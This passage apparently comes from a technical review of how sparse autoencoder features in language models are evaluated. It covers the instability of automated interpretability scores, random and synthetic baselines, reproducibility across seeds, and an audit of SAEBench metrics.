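Simulation scores may be noisy partly because they rest on few predictions. The definition refers to tokens, but the prompt printed in the paper calls for one number per passage. A correlation over ten passages has a standard deviation of about 0.33 even when the two sets of numbers are unrelated. Detection scores look steadier partly because they are coarse. With 20 yes-or-no answers, half of them on active passages, the score can change only in steps of 0.05.

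### How much depends on the procedure?

To see how general this is, van der Ben and colleagues scored roughly 250 latents per experiment on each of two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They varied four parts of the procedure, one at a time:

- the corpus (a general mix of text called the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of passages (five draws)
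- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original or one of three paraphrases).

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents ÷ (variance between latents + variance within latents)

If one latent scores 0.9 on both of two draws and another scores 0.5 on both, all the variance is between latents and the ICC is 1. If the scores depend only on the draw, the true ICC is 0, though an estimate from a sample can fall slightly below that. By a common convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.

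| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection is the most stable metric overall, but even detection is unstable when the corpus or the draw changes. Some change across corpora may be legitimate, because a latent for legal language may be harder to recognise in computer code, but a new draw should make no difference. Fuzzing is the only metric that changes a lot when the description is reworded.

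The instability matters most for picking out the best latents. When van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring latents on each draw, two lists based on detection shared about one latent on average, and lists based on simulation overlapped no more than expected by chance. Lists based on fuzzing overlapped somewhat more, sharing two or three latents on Pythia-160M. By contrast, when the descriptions were reworded, about nine of the top ten latents by detection stayed in the top ten.

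They also compared these effects with the effect of the kind of SAE, using BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs. On every metric and both models, the four procedural choices together accounted for more variance than the kind of SAE did. The kind of SAE accounted for at most 3% in seven of the eight cases. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, at 15%, where the corpus accounted for 46%. (The paper's main text gives slightly different percentages.)

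This result rules out comparing scores from two papers that used different procedures. It is weaker evidence against comparisons within one study, which average over many latents, so errors that vary from latent to latent mostly cancel out. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores ranged from 0.657 to 0.678 across kinds of SAE, from 0.611 to 0.629 across draws, and from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora. The kind of SAE changed the average about as much as the draw did, but a large enough study might detect a difference of that size if it held the corpus, draw and explainer fixed.

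Detection and fuzzing averages barely changed between draws, but the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, and average purity from 0.30 to 0.62. Independent draws for each latent can't explain this, because they should move the simulation average over more than 200 latents by only about 0.02. The five draws also came out in the same order on Apertus-8B, where average simulation scores went from −0.13 to 0.46. Each draw must therefore have had something in common across latents and models. It may have picked the same positions from every latent's ranked list of 100 passages.

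If so, giving both SAEs the same draw would remove much of the problem when comparing averages. Individual scores would still be unreliable. Correcting for the shared shift would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia-160M to only about 0.1, and a shift that affects every latent equally cannot change the order of a top-ten list.

### Agreement with people

The best-known reason to trust automated scores is that people tend to give answers similar to the model's. Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the procedure on 30 latents from SAEs with and without their C2R penalty. For each latent, a person read the activating passages, wrote a description and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. On average, 97.3% of each person's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. The correlation between a person's scores for the latents and the model's was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging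 from 0.63 to 0.86.

The correlation is more useful for ranking latents, because many of the individual predictions are easy. In Jin and colleagues' example prompt, the description is about round or circular shapes, and nine of the 15 passages contain no word for anything round. Scores on most of their SAEs average about 0.92, or roughly one mistake per latent. Latents differ by so few mistakes that a few disagreements can change their order. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a harder human test, in which people choose between a passage that activates the latent and one with a similar meaning that does not.

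Average scores for whole SAEs seem to depend little on which model judges the features. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, five kinds of SAE kept the same order, from C2R at the top to TopK at the bottom. But the top three were within half a percentage point of one another under GPT-5-mini, so most of that order means little.

A model's scores can agree closely with people's and still change a lot from one draw of passages to the next. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the people and the model worked from the same passages, so luck in the choice of passages affected both in the same way. For example, if a score is the sum of the latent's true interpretability, the luck of the draw and the judge's own error, with variances of 1, 7 and 2, then two judges who see the same passages will have a correlation of (1 + 7)/10 = 0.8. Scores from two different draws will have a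 correlation of only 1/10 = 0.1.

A longer exam is more reliable, and so is a score based on more passages. If one draw has an ICC of ρ, the average of m independent draws has a reliability of

mρ ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Reaching an ICC of 0.75 for detection would require averaging about 14 draws on Pythia-160M and about 40 on Apertus-8B. Averaging would not help simulation or purity as van der Ben and colleagues measured them, because both had an ICC of zero.

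There is some evidence that longer tests work in practice. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test latents without using written descriptions. They argue that a latent can be interpretable even if its meaning is hard to put into words, and that a low score may reflect a bad description of a good latent. In their intruder test, a judge sees five passages and has to find the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it to a similar degree. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

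Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and averaged 65% accuracy. Their scores had a 0.84 correlation with Claude Sonnet 3.5's. They answered 10 to 20 questions per latent and Claude answered 100, so their agreement cannot come only from seeing the same passages. The questions covered activations from the weakest tenth to the strongest. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance.

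On the same latents, the human scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. This nearly reverses the ranking by stability, in which detection did best and fuzzing looked unreliable. The comparison is a little unfair to both methods because the people were taking the intruder test, but it shows that the most stable score is not necessarily the closest to human judgment. A version of the intruder test that takes much less compute checks whether a small text-embedding model places the activating passages close together. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.48, no better than detection's.

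Results for images are similar. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts the automated score to vision SAEs and reports that the adapted score matched people's judgments of the explanations in a user study. Standard SAE metrics did not correlate with this score or with one another, so they could not have replaced it.

### What a high score can miss

Most automated tests choose their positive examples from passages in which the latent is active. They can check whether those passages fit the description, but they rarely check whether the latent is active on every passage that fits. A latent that responds to only half of harmful requests could get a perfect score, because the other half would almost never appear in the test.

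Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write 10 similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it. Of 1,347 latents for Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

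A generated passage might fail to activate a latent because the language model wrote it badly. To check, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare new passages with a latent's real examples, without saying where the new ones came from. People rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to come from the latents, and feature absorption is one known cause.

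Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven kinds of SAE. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries had better automated interpretability scores, so the two measures can lead to opposite choices of dictionary size. However, Tian and colleagues excluded latents from the sensitivity results if they were rarely active or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of latents in the largest dictionaries.

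They generated passages from examples because descriptions can be wrong. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to find out how a description fails, using four measures:

- Clarity tests whether passages written from the description activate the latent more than random text does.
- Responsiveness tests whether natural passages that show the concept activate the latent more than other natural passages do.
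- Purity tests whether strong activations are limited to the concept, as described above.
- Faithfulness tests whether changing the latent's value makes the subject model produce more text about the concept.

In one example, a unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Purity and responsiveness are high because the passages that activate the unit mention belts. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Rewriting the description would fix this. Low purity can point to a different problem, such as a unit that responds to several unrelated things.

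Puri and colleagues also looked at descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that another team had optimised for a simulation score. The neurons in the top 10% by that score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, and worse purity.

Faithfulness is the only one of the four measures that involves the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, close to guessing, although its effect was easy to describe. Scores based on inputs alone will undervalue latents like this one.

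A test can also miss a latent's second meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only one token in 10,000. A random set of test passages will probably mention neither. The description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the scorer correctly predicts that the latent will never be active. Including passages that activate the latent helps, but if the test uses only those that activate it most strongly, they may all be about Socrates.

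Their alternative shows the scorer three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation, and asks it to rank them by activation. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. They applied the test to more than 600 SAEs and grouped latents by dominance, meaning the average share of an input's total activation that comes from the latent. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 65% of the SAEs, though the difference was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. The difference is small, but it affects the latents that contribute most to each reconstruction, and a simple average gives them the same weight as any other latent.

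## Can a method score well without finding real features?

An SAE can fail to find the features the subject model uses and still reconstruct activations well, pass task tests and have latents that are easy to describe. Researchers test for this failure by planting known features in synthetic data, randomizing part of the SAE or the subject model, and checking whether a second training run finds the same latents.

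### Recovering planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations that fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so every SAE had the right size and sparsity. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the closest latent direction, which is 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

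When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting, so the activations contain enough information to recover them.

Simple geometry can account for most of that 67%. Suppose an SAE has random directions, uses the k directions closest to the activation, weights each by its reading, and rescales the sum to fit as well as possible. Then

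Explained variance ≈ kq ÷ (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the average squared cosine between the activation and those k directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest 20 have a q of about 0.08, which gives 1.6 ÷ 2.52, or 63%. A dictionary that has learned nothing about the features could therefore score almost as well as the three SAEs that failed.

In a more realistic version, some features occurred in 1 of every 16 activations and others in 1 of every 300,000. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

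Reconstruction error is summed over activations, so each feature counts in proportion to how often it occurs, which favours common features. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE that missed the rarest half would lose less than about one percentage point of explained variance, so training does almost nothing to make it learn those features.

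### SynthSAEBench

The features in that experiment occur independently, unlike real features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger synthetic data set with more structure, which Chanin later used to audit benchmark scores. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a feature like "dog" can occur only when "animal" does, and never alongside a sibling like "bird". Random correlations make some other features tend to occur together.

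The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because researchers expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Two scores compare these latents with the planted features:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs.
- The F1 score measures detection. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and combines precision P (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall R (how often the latent is active when the feature is present): F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72.

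Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more variance while its MCC and F1 fell, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

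The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the activations reached 0.97, although it had labels for every feature, which SAEs do not. The information was in the activations, so the SAEs' errors come from how they are built and trained.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when features really are linear directions is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is harder to interpret because nobody knows how numerous, correlated or hierarchical the features in real models are. Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed for hierarchies, recovered no more features than BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs in the data without hierarchies.

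The training recipe may matter too. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench with an L0 of 20, TopK had the highest average similarity to the planted features (0.64) and Matryoshka the lowest (0.31), just below BatchTopK (0.32). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified Matryoshka's training to reduce dead latents, and the two teams also averaged similarity differently. It is unclear which of these differences reversed the order. Even with the true features known, the two sets of results don't settle which kind of SAE is best.

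### SAEs with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues used null baselines instead. They trained SAEs in which one part stays at, or close to, its random starting values:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
- In the softly frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This allows a turn of up to 37°.
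- In the frozen encoder, the directions along which the SAE reads the activation never change. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table compares these baselines with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All have 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
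|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

An automated interpretability test, on which guessing gives 0.5, scored 200 latents from each SAE. The softly frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The SAE with the frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

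Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they compare full training with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. The softly frozen decoder comes close to full training on reconstruction, automated interpretability and RAVEL, and the frozen decoder comes close on probing.

The RAVEL scores should also be compared with the 0.5 that an SAE can get by copying everything or nothing. Full training beats that by 0.22 and the frozen decoder by only 0.05. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, but only because even those SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53.

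One-latent probing has a similar problem. In SAEBench, the best single coordinate of Gemma's raw activation reached 65%, about the same as the softly frozen decoder and the frozen encoder here. Full training adds only about seven points, which leaves little room to distinguish a good dictionary from a random one. With five latents, the fully trained SAE's lead over the best baseline grows from 3 points to 5.

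Across both models and all three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per SAE, some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect. Training clearly improves SAEs, but a high score is weak evidence that an SAE is well trained, since a heavily restricted SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, close to a score of 0.90 that would otherwise look impressive.

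### How random are the baselines?

The softly frozen decoder is the strongest baseline and the least random. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If tens of thousands of latents each turn this far, they can learn a great deal.

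Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37° of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This practically rules out a latent that points straight at the feature, but a latent could still point partly towards it.

They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lets each direction turn by at most 18°. Explained variance was 0.691, compared with 0.430 for a frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions, and the RAVEL score was 0.681, compared with 0.562. This closed about 60% of the gap between the frozen decoder and full training in explained variance, and 75% on RAVEL.

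Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs work in much the same way, making small adjustments to random directions without discovering new ones, which they call lazy training. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against a final 0.86, while most directions had barely moved. But an SAE could also learn much of what it knows about real features through small movements, in which case the softly frozen decoder is a partly trained SAE and not a null baseline. The softly frozen decoder did no better than the fully frozen one on probing, which fits their view better.

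The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the data, because its random directions follow the covariance of real activations. When directions are drawn uniformly at random instead, explained variance drops from 0.570 to 0.430, close to the 0.41 predicted by the geometric formula above. For Llama-3-8B, the formula predicts 0.30, and the measured values were 0.27 and 0.29. The fully frozen decoder therefore reconstructs activations about as well as random directions should, which makes it a useful baseline for explained variance.

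The frozen encoder's directions are random, but its inputs are activations from a trained model, which are similar for similar texts. Some of the encoder's latents should therefore respond to something recognisable, just as annotators found patterns along random directions in BERT.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and their experiments support this narrower criticism well. They suggest training the baselines alongside any new kind of SAE.

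### SAEs on untrained models

A complementary test trains the SAE normally but randomises the subject model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained version with several alternatives:

- the model as it was before training
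- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces the embedding with fresh noise every time a token occurs.

In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the control were near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in smaller models. Their reconstruction scores were also often similar.

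The latents help explain the high scores. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. An untrained model gives this token the same embedding every time, and the activations in later layers still consistently reflect that embedding. A language model can easily predict where such a latent is active, even though the untrained model hasn't learned what the word means.

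Random weights can preserve sparse structure. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse code z. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

Automated scores missed a difference that a simple measure picked up. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity spreads over different tokens:

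Token entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the latent's activity that falls on a given token. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. It needs to be read alongside an interpretability score, because the noise control had high entropy without any meaningful latents. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a high score, whereas in the randomised models scores generally fell as entropy rose.

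An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title makes a narrower claim about the metrics, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Even the narrower claim is a serious problem for comparisons between subject models, because if an untrained model can tie with a trained one, a tie between two trained models is poor evidence that their features are equally interpretable.

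### Do different seeds find the same features?

If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, training it again from a different random start should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

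Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents that appeared in more SAEs had higher automated interpretability scores on average, but many unshared latents were also easy to describe. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and has a detection score of 0.87. Its closest partner in the other SAE responds to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

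In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined how much the unshared latents matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, took each latent in one SAE, and counted how many of the other SAEs contained a similar direction, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). This is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller and the comparison ignored encoder directions.

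Removing unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. Removing stable ones did far more damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

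However, the unstable latents from one SAE together covered nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so they were not simply noise. This can happen because different sets of directions can span the same space. For example, the four perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on span the same four-dimensional space as four equal mixtures of them, such as (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½), but every direction in one set has a cosine of only 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other. Two SAEs that had learned these sets would share no latents by the 0.7 threshold.

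Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared across seeds almost every time, while latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way. If much of it does, differences between seeds matter little for reconstruction, but they are a large problem for anyone who wants to treat an individual unstable latent as a real unit of the model.

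### What reproducibility can show

Checking agreement between seeds can reveal failures that automated interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but the latents could still get high detection scores.

The same check should detect the frozen baselines. Starting directions from two seeds are nearly perpendicular, so if two softly frozen latents both turned as far as they could towards the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To reach 0.7, each would have to turn about 57° towards that feature, well past the 37° limit. The many stable latents in GPT-2 are therefore evidence against lazy training, at least in that model. Korznikov and colleagues trained larger SAEs on Gemma with half as much data, and the latents in those SAEs may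 have stayed closer to their starting directions.

The amount of training data affects reproducibility much more than it affects many standard scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered and one-latent probing were already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's definition, a BatchTopK SAE shared only 2% of its latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. These figures may be too high, because in two of three example pairs from a ReLU SAE, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights.

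More data alone may never make two SAEs agree fully. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the SAEs will converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, all the best solutions to the training objective contain the same features and training finds one of those solutions. The mixtures in the four-dimensional example show how the first of these conditions can fail. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% when they extended training to 10 billion tokens.

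Reproducibility also varies by kind of SAE, and the most reproducible kind is not the best at reconstruction. On GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64. But the ReLU SAE explained less variance (0.833 against 0.892). JumpReLU offers a better trade-off than TopK. At an explained variance of 0.902, 4% of its latents were unstable, compared with 12% for TopK.

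A latent can also be reproducible and wrong. If feature absorption merges "short" with "starts with S" in every training run, the resulting latents will match across seeds.

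## Are benchmark scores precise enough to rank methods?

Training an SAE design from a new seed produces partly different latents, so its benchmark scores vary between training runs. The tests add further randomness when they sample latents and train probes. Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench measured both effects and checked whether better SAEs get higher scores. It found that the benchmark can distinguish very different SAEs but rarely close variants of one design. It also concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests, SCR and TPP.

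The audit covers six tests: the original sparse probing test, its newer version with 113 datasets, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and automated interpretability. It leaves out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which Chanin regards as a diagnosis of one fault rather than a measure of general quality.

### Five requirements

Chanin lists five properties that a good metric should have:

- The score rises with the true quality of an SAE, wherever that quality is known.
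- The score improves as an SAE trains.
- Repeating the test on the same SAE with a different seed gives nearly the same score.
- Differences between SAEs are much larger than the fluctuations between checkpoints (saved copies) of one SAE during training.
- Settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents a probe may use, give the same ranking.

No single set of SAEs can test all five, so the audit has three parts. Chanin reran each test on a fixed SAE, followed scores through training, and compared scores with known quality on synthetic data.

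### The smallest difference that two runs can establish

For the first check, Chanin ran every test once with each of five seeds on a public Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. The SAE never changed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test.

The spread determines how far apart two scores must be before the gap means anything. Suppose a researcher tests two equally good SAEs once each. If single scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s known exactly, chance would produce a gap larger than 1.96 times that figure in only 5% of comparisons. But five reruns give only a rough estimate of s, so the t-distribution, which allows for this, raises the multiplier to 2.78:

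Smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The threshold is 3.93 × s. For the 113-dataset probing test with five latents, s is 0.002, so the threshold is about 0.008. The threshold is about 0.075 for RAVEL's cause score (s = 0.019) and about 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents removed (s = 0.021). The last column of the table gives the threshold when each SAE's score is an average of five runs.

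| Test | Average score | s | Threshold, one run each | Threshold, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
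| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.031 |

The TPP threshold is nearly as large as the average TPP score, so one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single pair of runs to separate them. For example, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* reported that TPP fell from 0.025 to 0.017 after pruning. This drop of 0.008 is well below the threshold of about 0.04 for TPP scores of that size on the audited SAE (with 10 latents removed).

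RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each have a standard deviation of almost 0.02 across runs, but the overall score, which is their average, varies by only 0.001. This is possible only if the two scores move in opposite directions, so a run that changes more of the target facts also disturbs more of the others. Papers should therefore compare overall RAVEL scores and be skeptical of a gap in the cause score alone.

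Automated interpretability is also fairly steady here, because its score averages over 1,000 latents.

With S runs per SAE, the threshold is t × s × √(2/S), where t depends on the total number of runs. This gives 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five, which are the values used in the table. Chanin's audit gives roughly 1.6s and 1.0s, so averaging over runs lowers the threshold by less than the audit implies.

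These thresholds also don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin did the same reruns on three more, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that noise varies by a factor of up to about two. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the noise varies far more, from 0.003 on Llama to 0.025 on a smaller Gemma SAE, so the threshold ranges from 0.01 to 0.10. Anyone comparing subject models should measure the noise on each one.

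Even a correct threshold accounts only for randomness in the test. It can show that one particular SAE scores higher than another. Comparing the methods that produced them also requires accounting for differences between training runs, so it takes a larger score gap or more training seeds.

### Scores that fall during training

For the second check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, with 50 or 100 active latents, and tested 28 checkpoints of each SAE. Scores for probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL overall improved as training went on.

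SCR and TPP often got worse during training. With 50 or more latents removed, both scores fell for all four SAEs. With only 10 removed, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For the BatchTopK SAE with 50 active latents, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the rest of the run after warm-up. That drop is three times the smallest reliable difference, and it would suggest that most of the training made the SAE worse.

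A falling score doesn't prove that a test is bad, because an SAE could become worse at separating concepts as it trains, since the training objective favours absorption. But absorption doesn't seem to explain the fall in SCR that Ghosh and colleagues found. In one set of their SAEs, as training went from 5 to 50 million randomly chosen tokens, absorption rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, but SCR with 20 latents removed fell from 0.23 to −0.08. With a different way of choosing the training data, absorption rose from 0.16 to 0.37 and SCR hardly changed (0.19 to 0.18).

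### A perfect dictionary that loses

The third check avoids this ambiguity because the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, five kinds at seven sparsity levels, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. One probing task, for instance, is to determine whether feature 1,347 is present in an activation.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so Chanin assumed that they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about rarer features serve as a control, since an SAE should get no credit for features it hasn't learned. The table shows how well each test's ranking of the SAEs matches their ranking by MCC, which measures how closely their directions match the true ones. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship, and −1 the reverse order. The columns give the number of latents used for probing, or removed for TPP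 and SCR.

| Test | 1 (probing) or 10 | 4 (probing) or 100 | 16 (probing) or 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, rare features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing behaves as it should, but TPP does not. TPP tracks quality better on features that the SAEs are not expected to have than on features they are expected to have. No TPP setting both improves during training and is related to quality. With 10 latents removed, the score improves during training but is unrelated to quality. With 500 removed, it is related to quality but falls during training.

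SCR seems to work well when 10 latents are removed but is badly misleading when 500 are. Even with 10 removed, Chanin's perfect dictionary, whose latents match the 4,096 common features exactly, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect dictionary has a single latent for the unwanted concept, so removing 10 latents also removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the concept over 10 latents would lose less. If this is right, SCR gives lower scores to SAEs that concentrate a concept in one latent, though it was meant to reward them.

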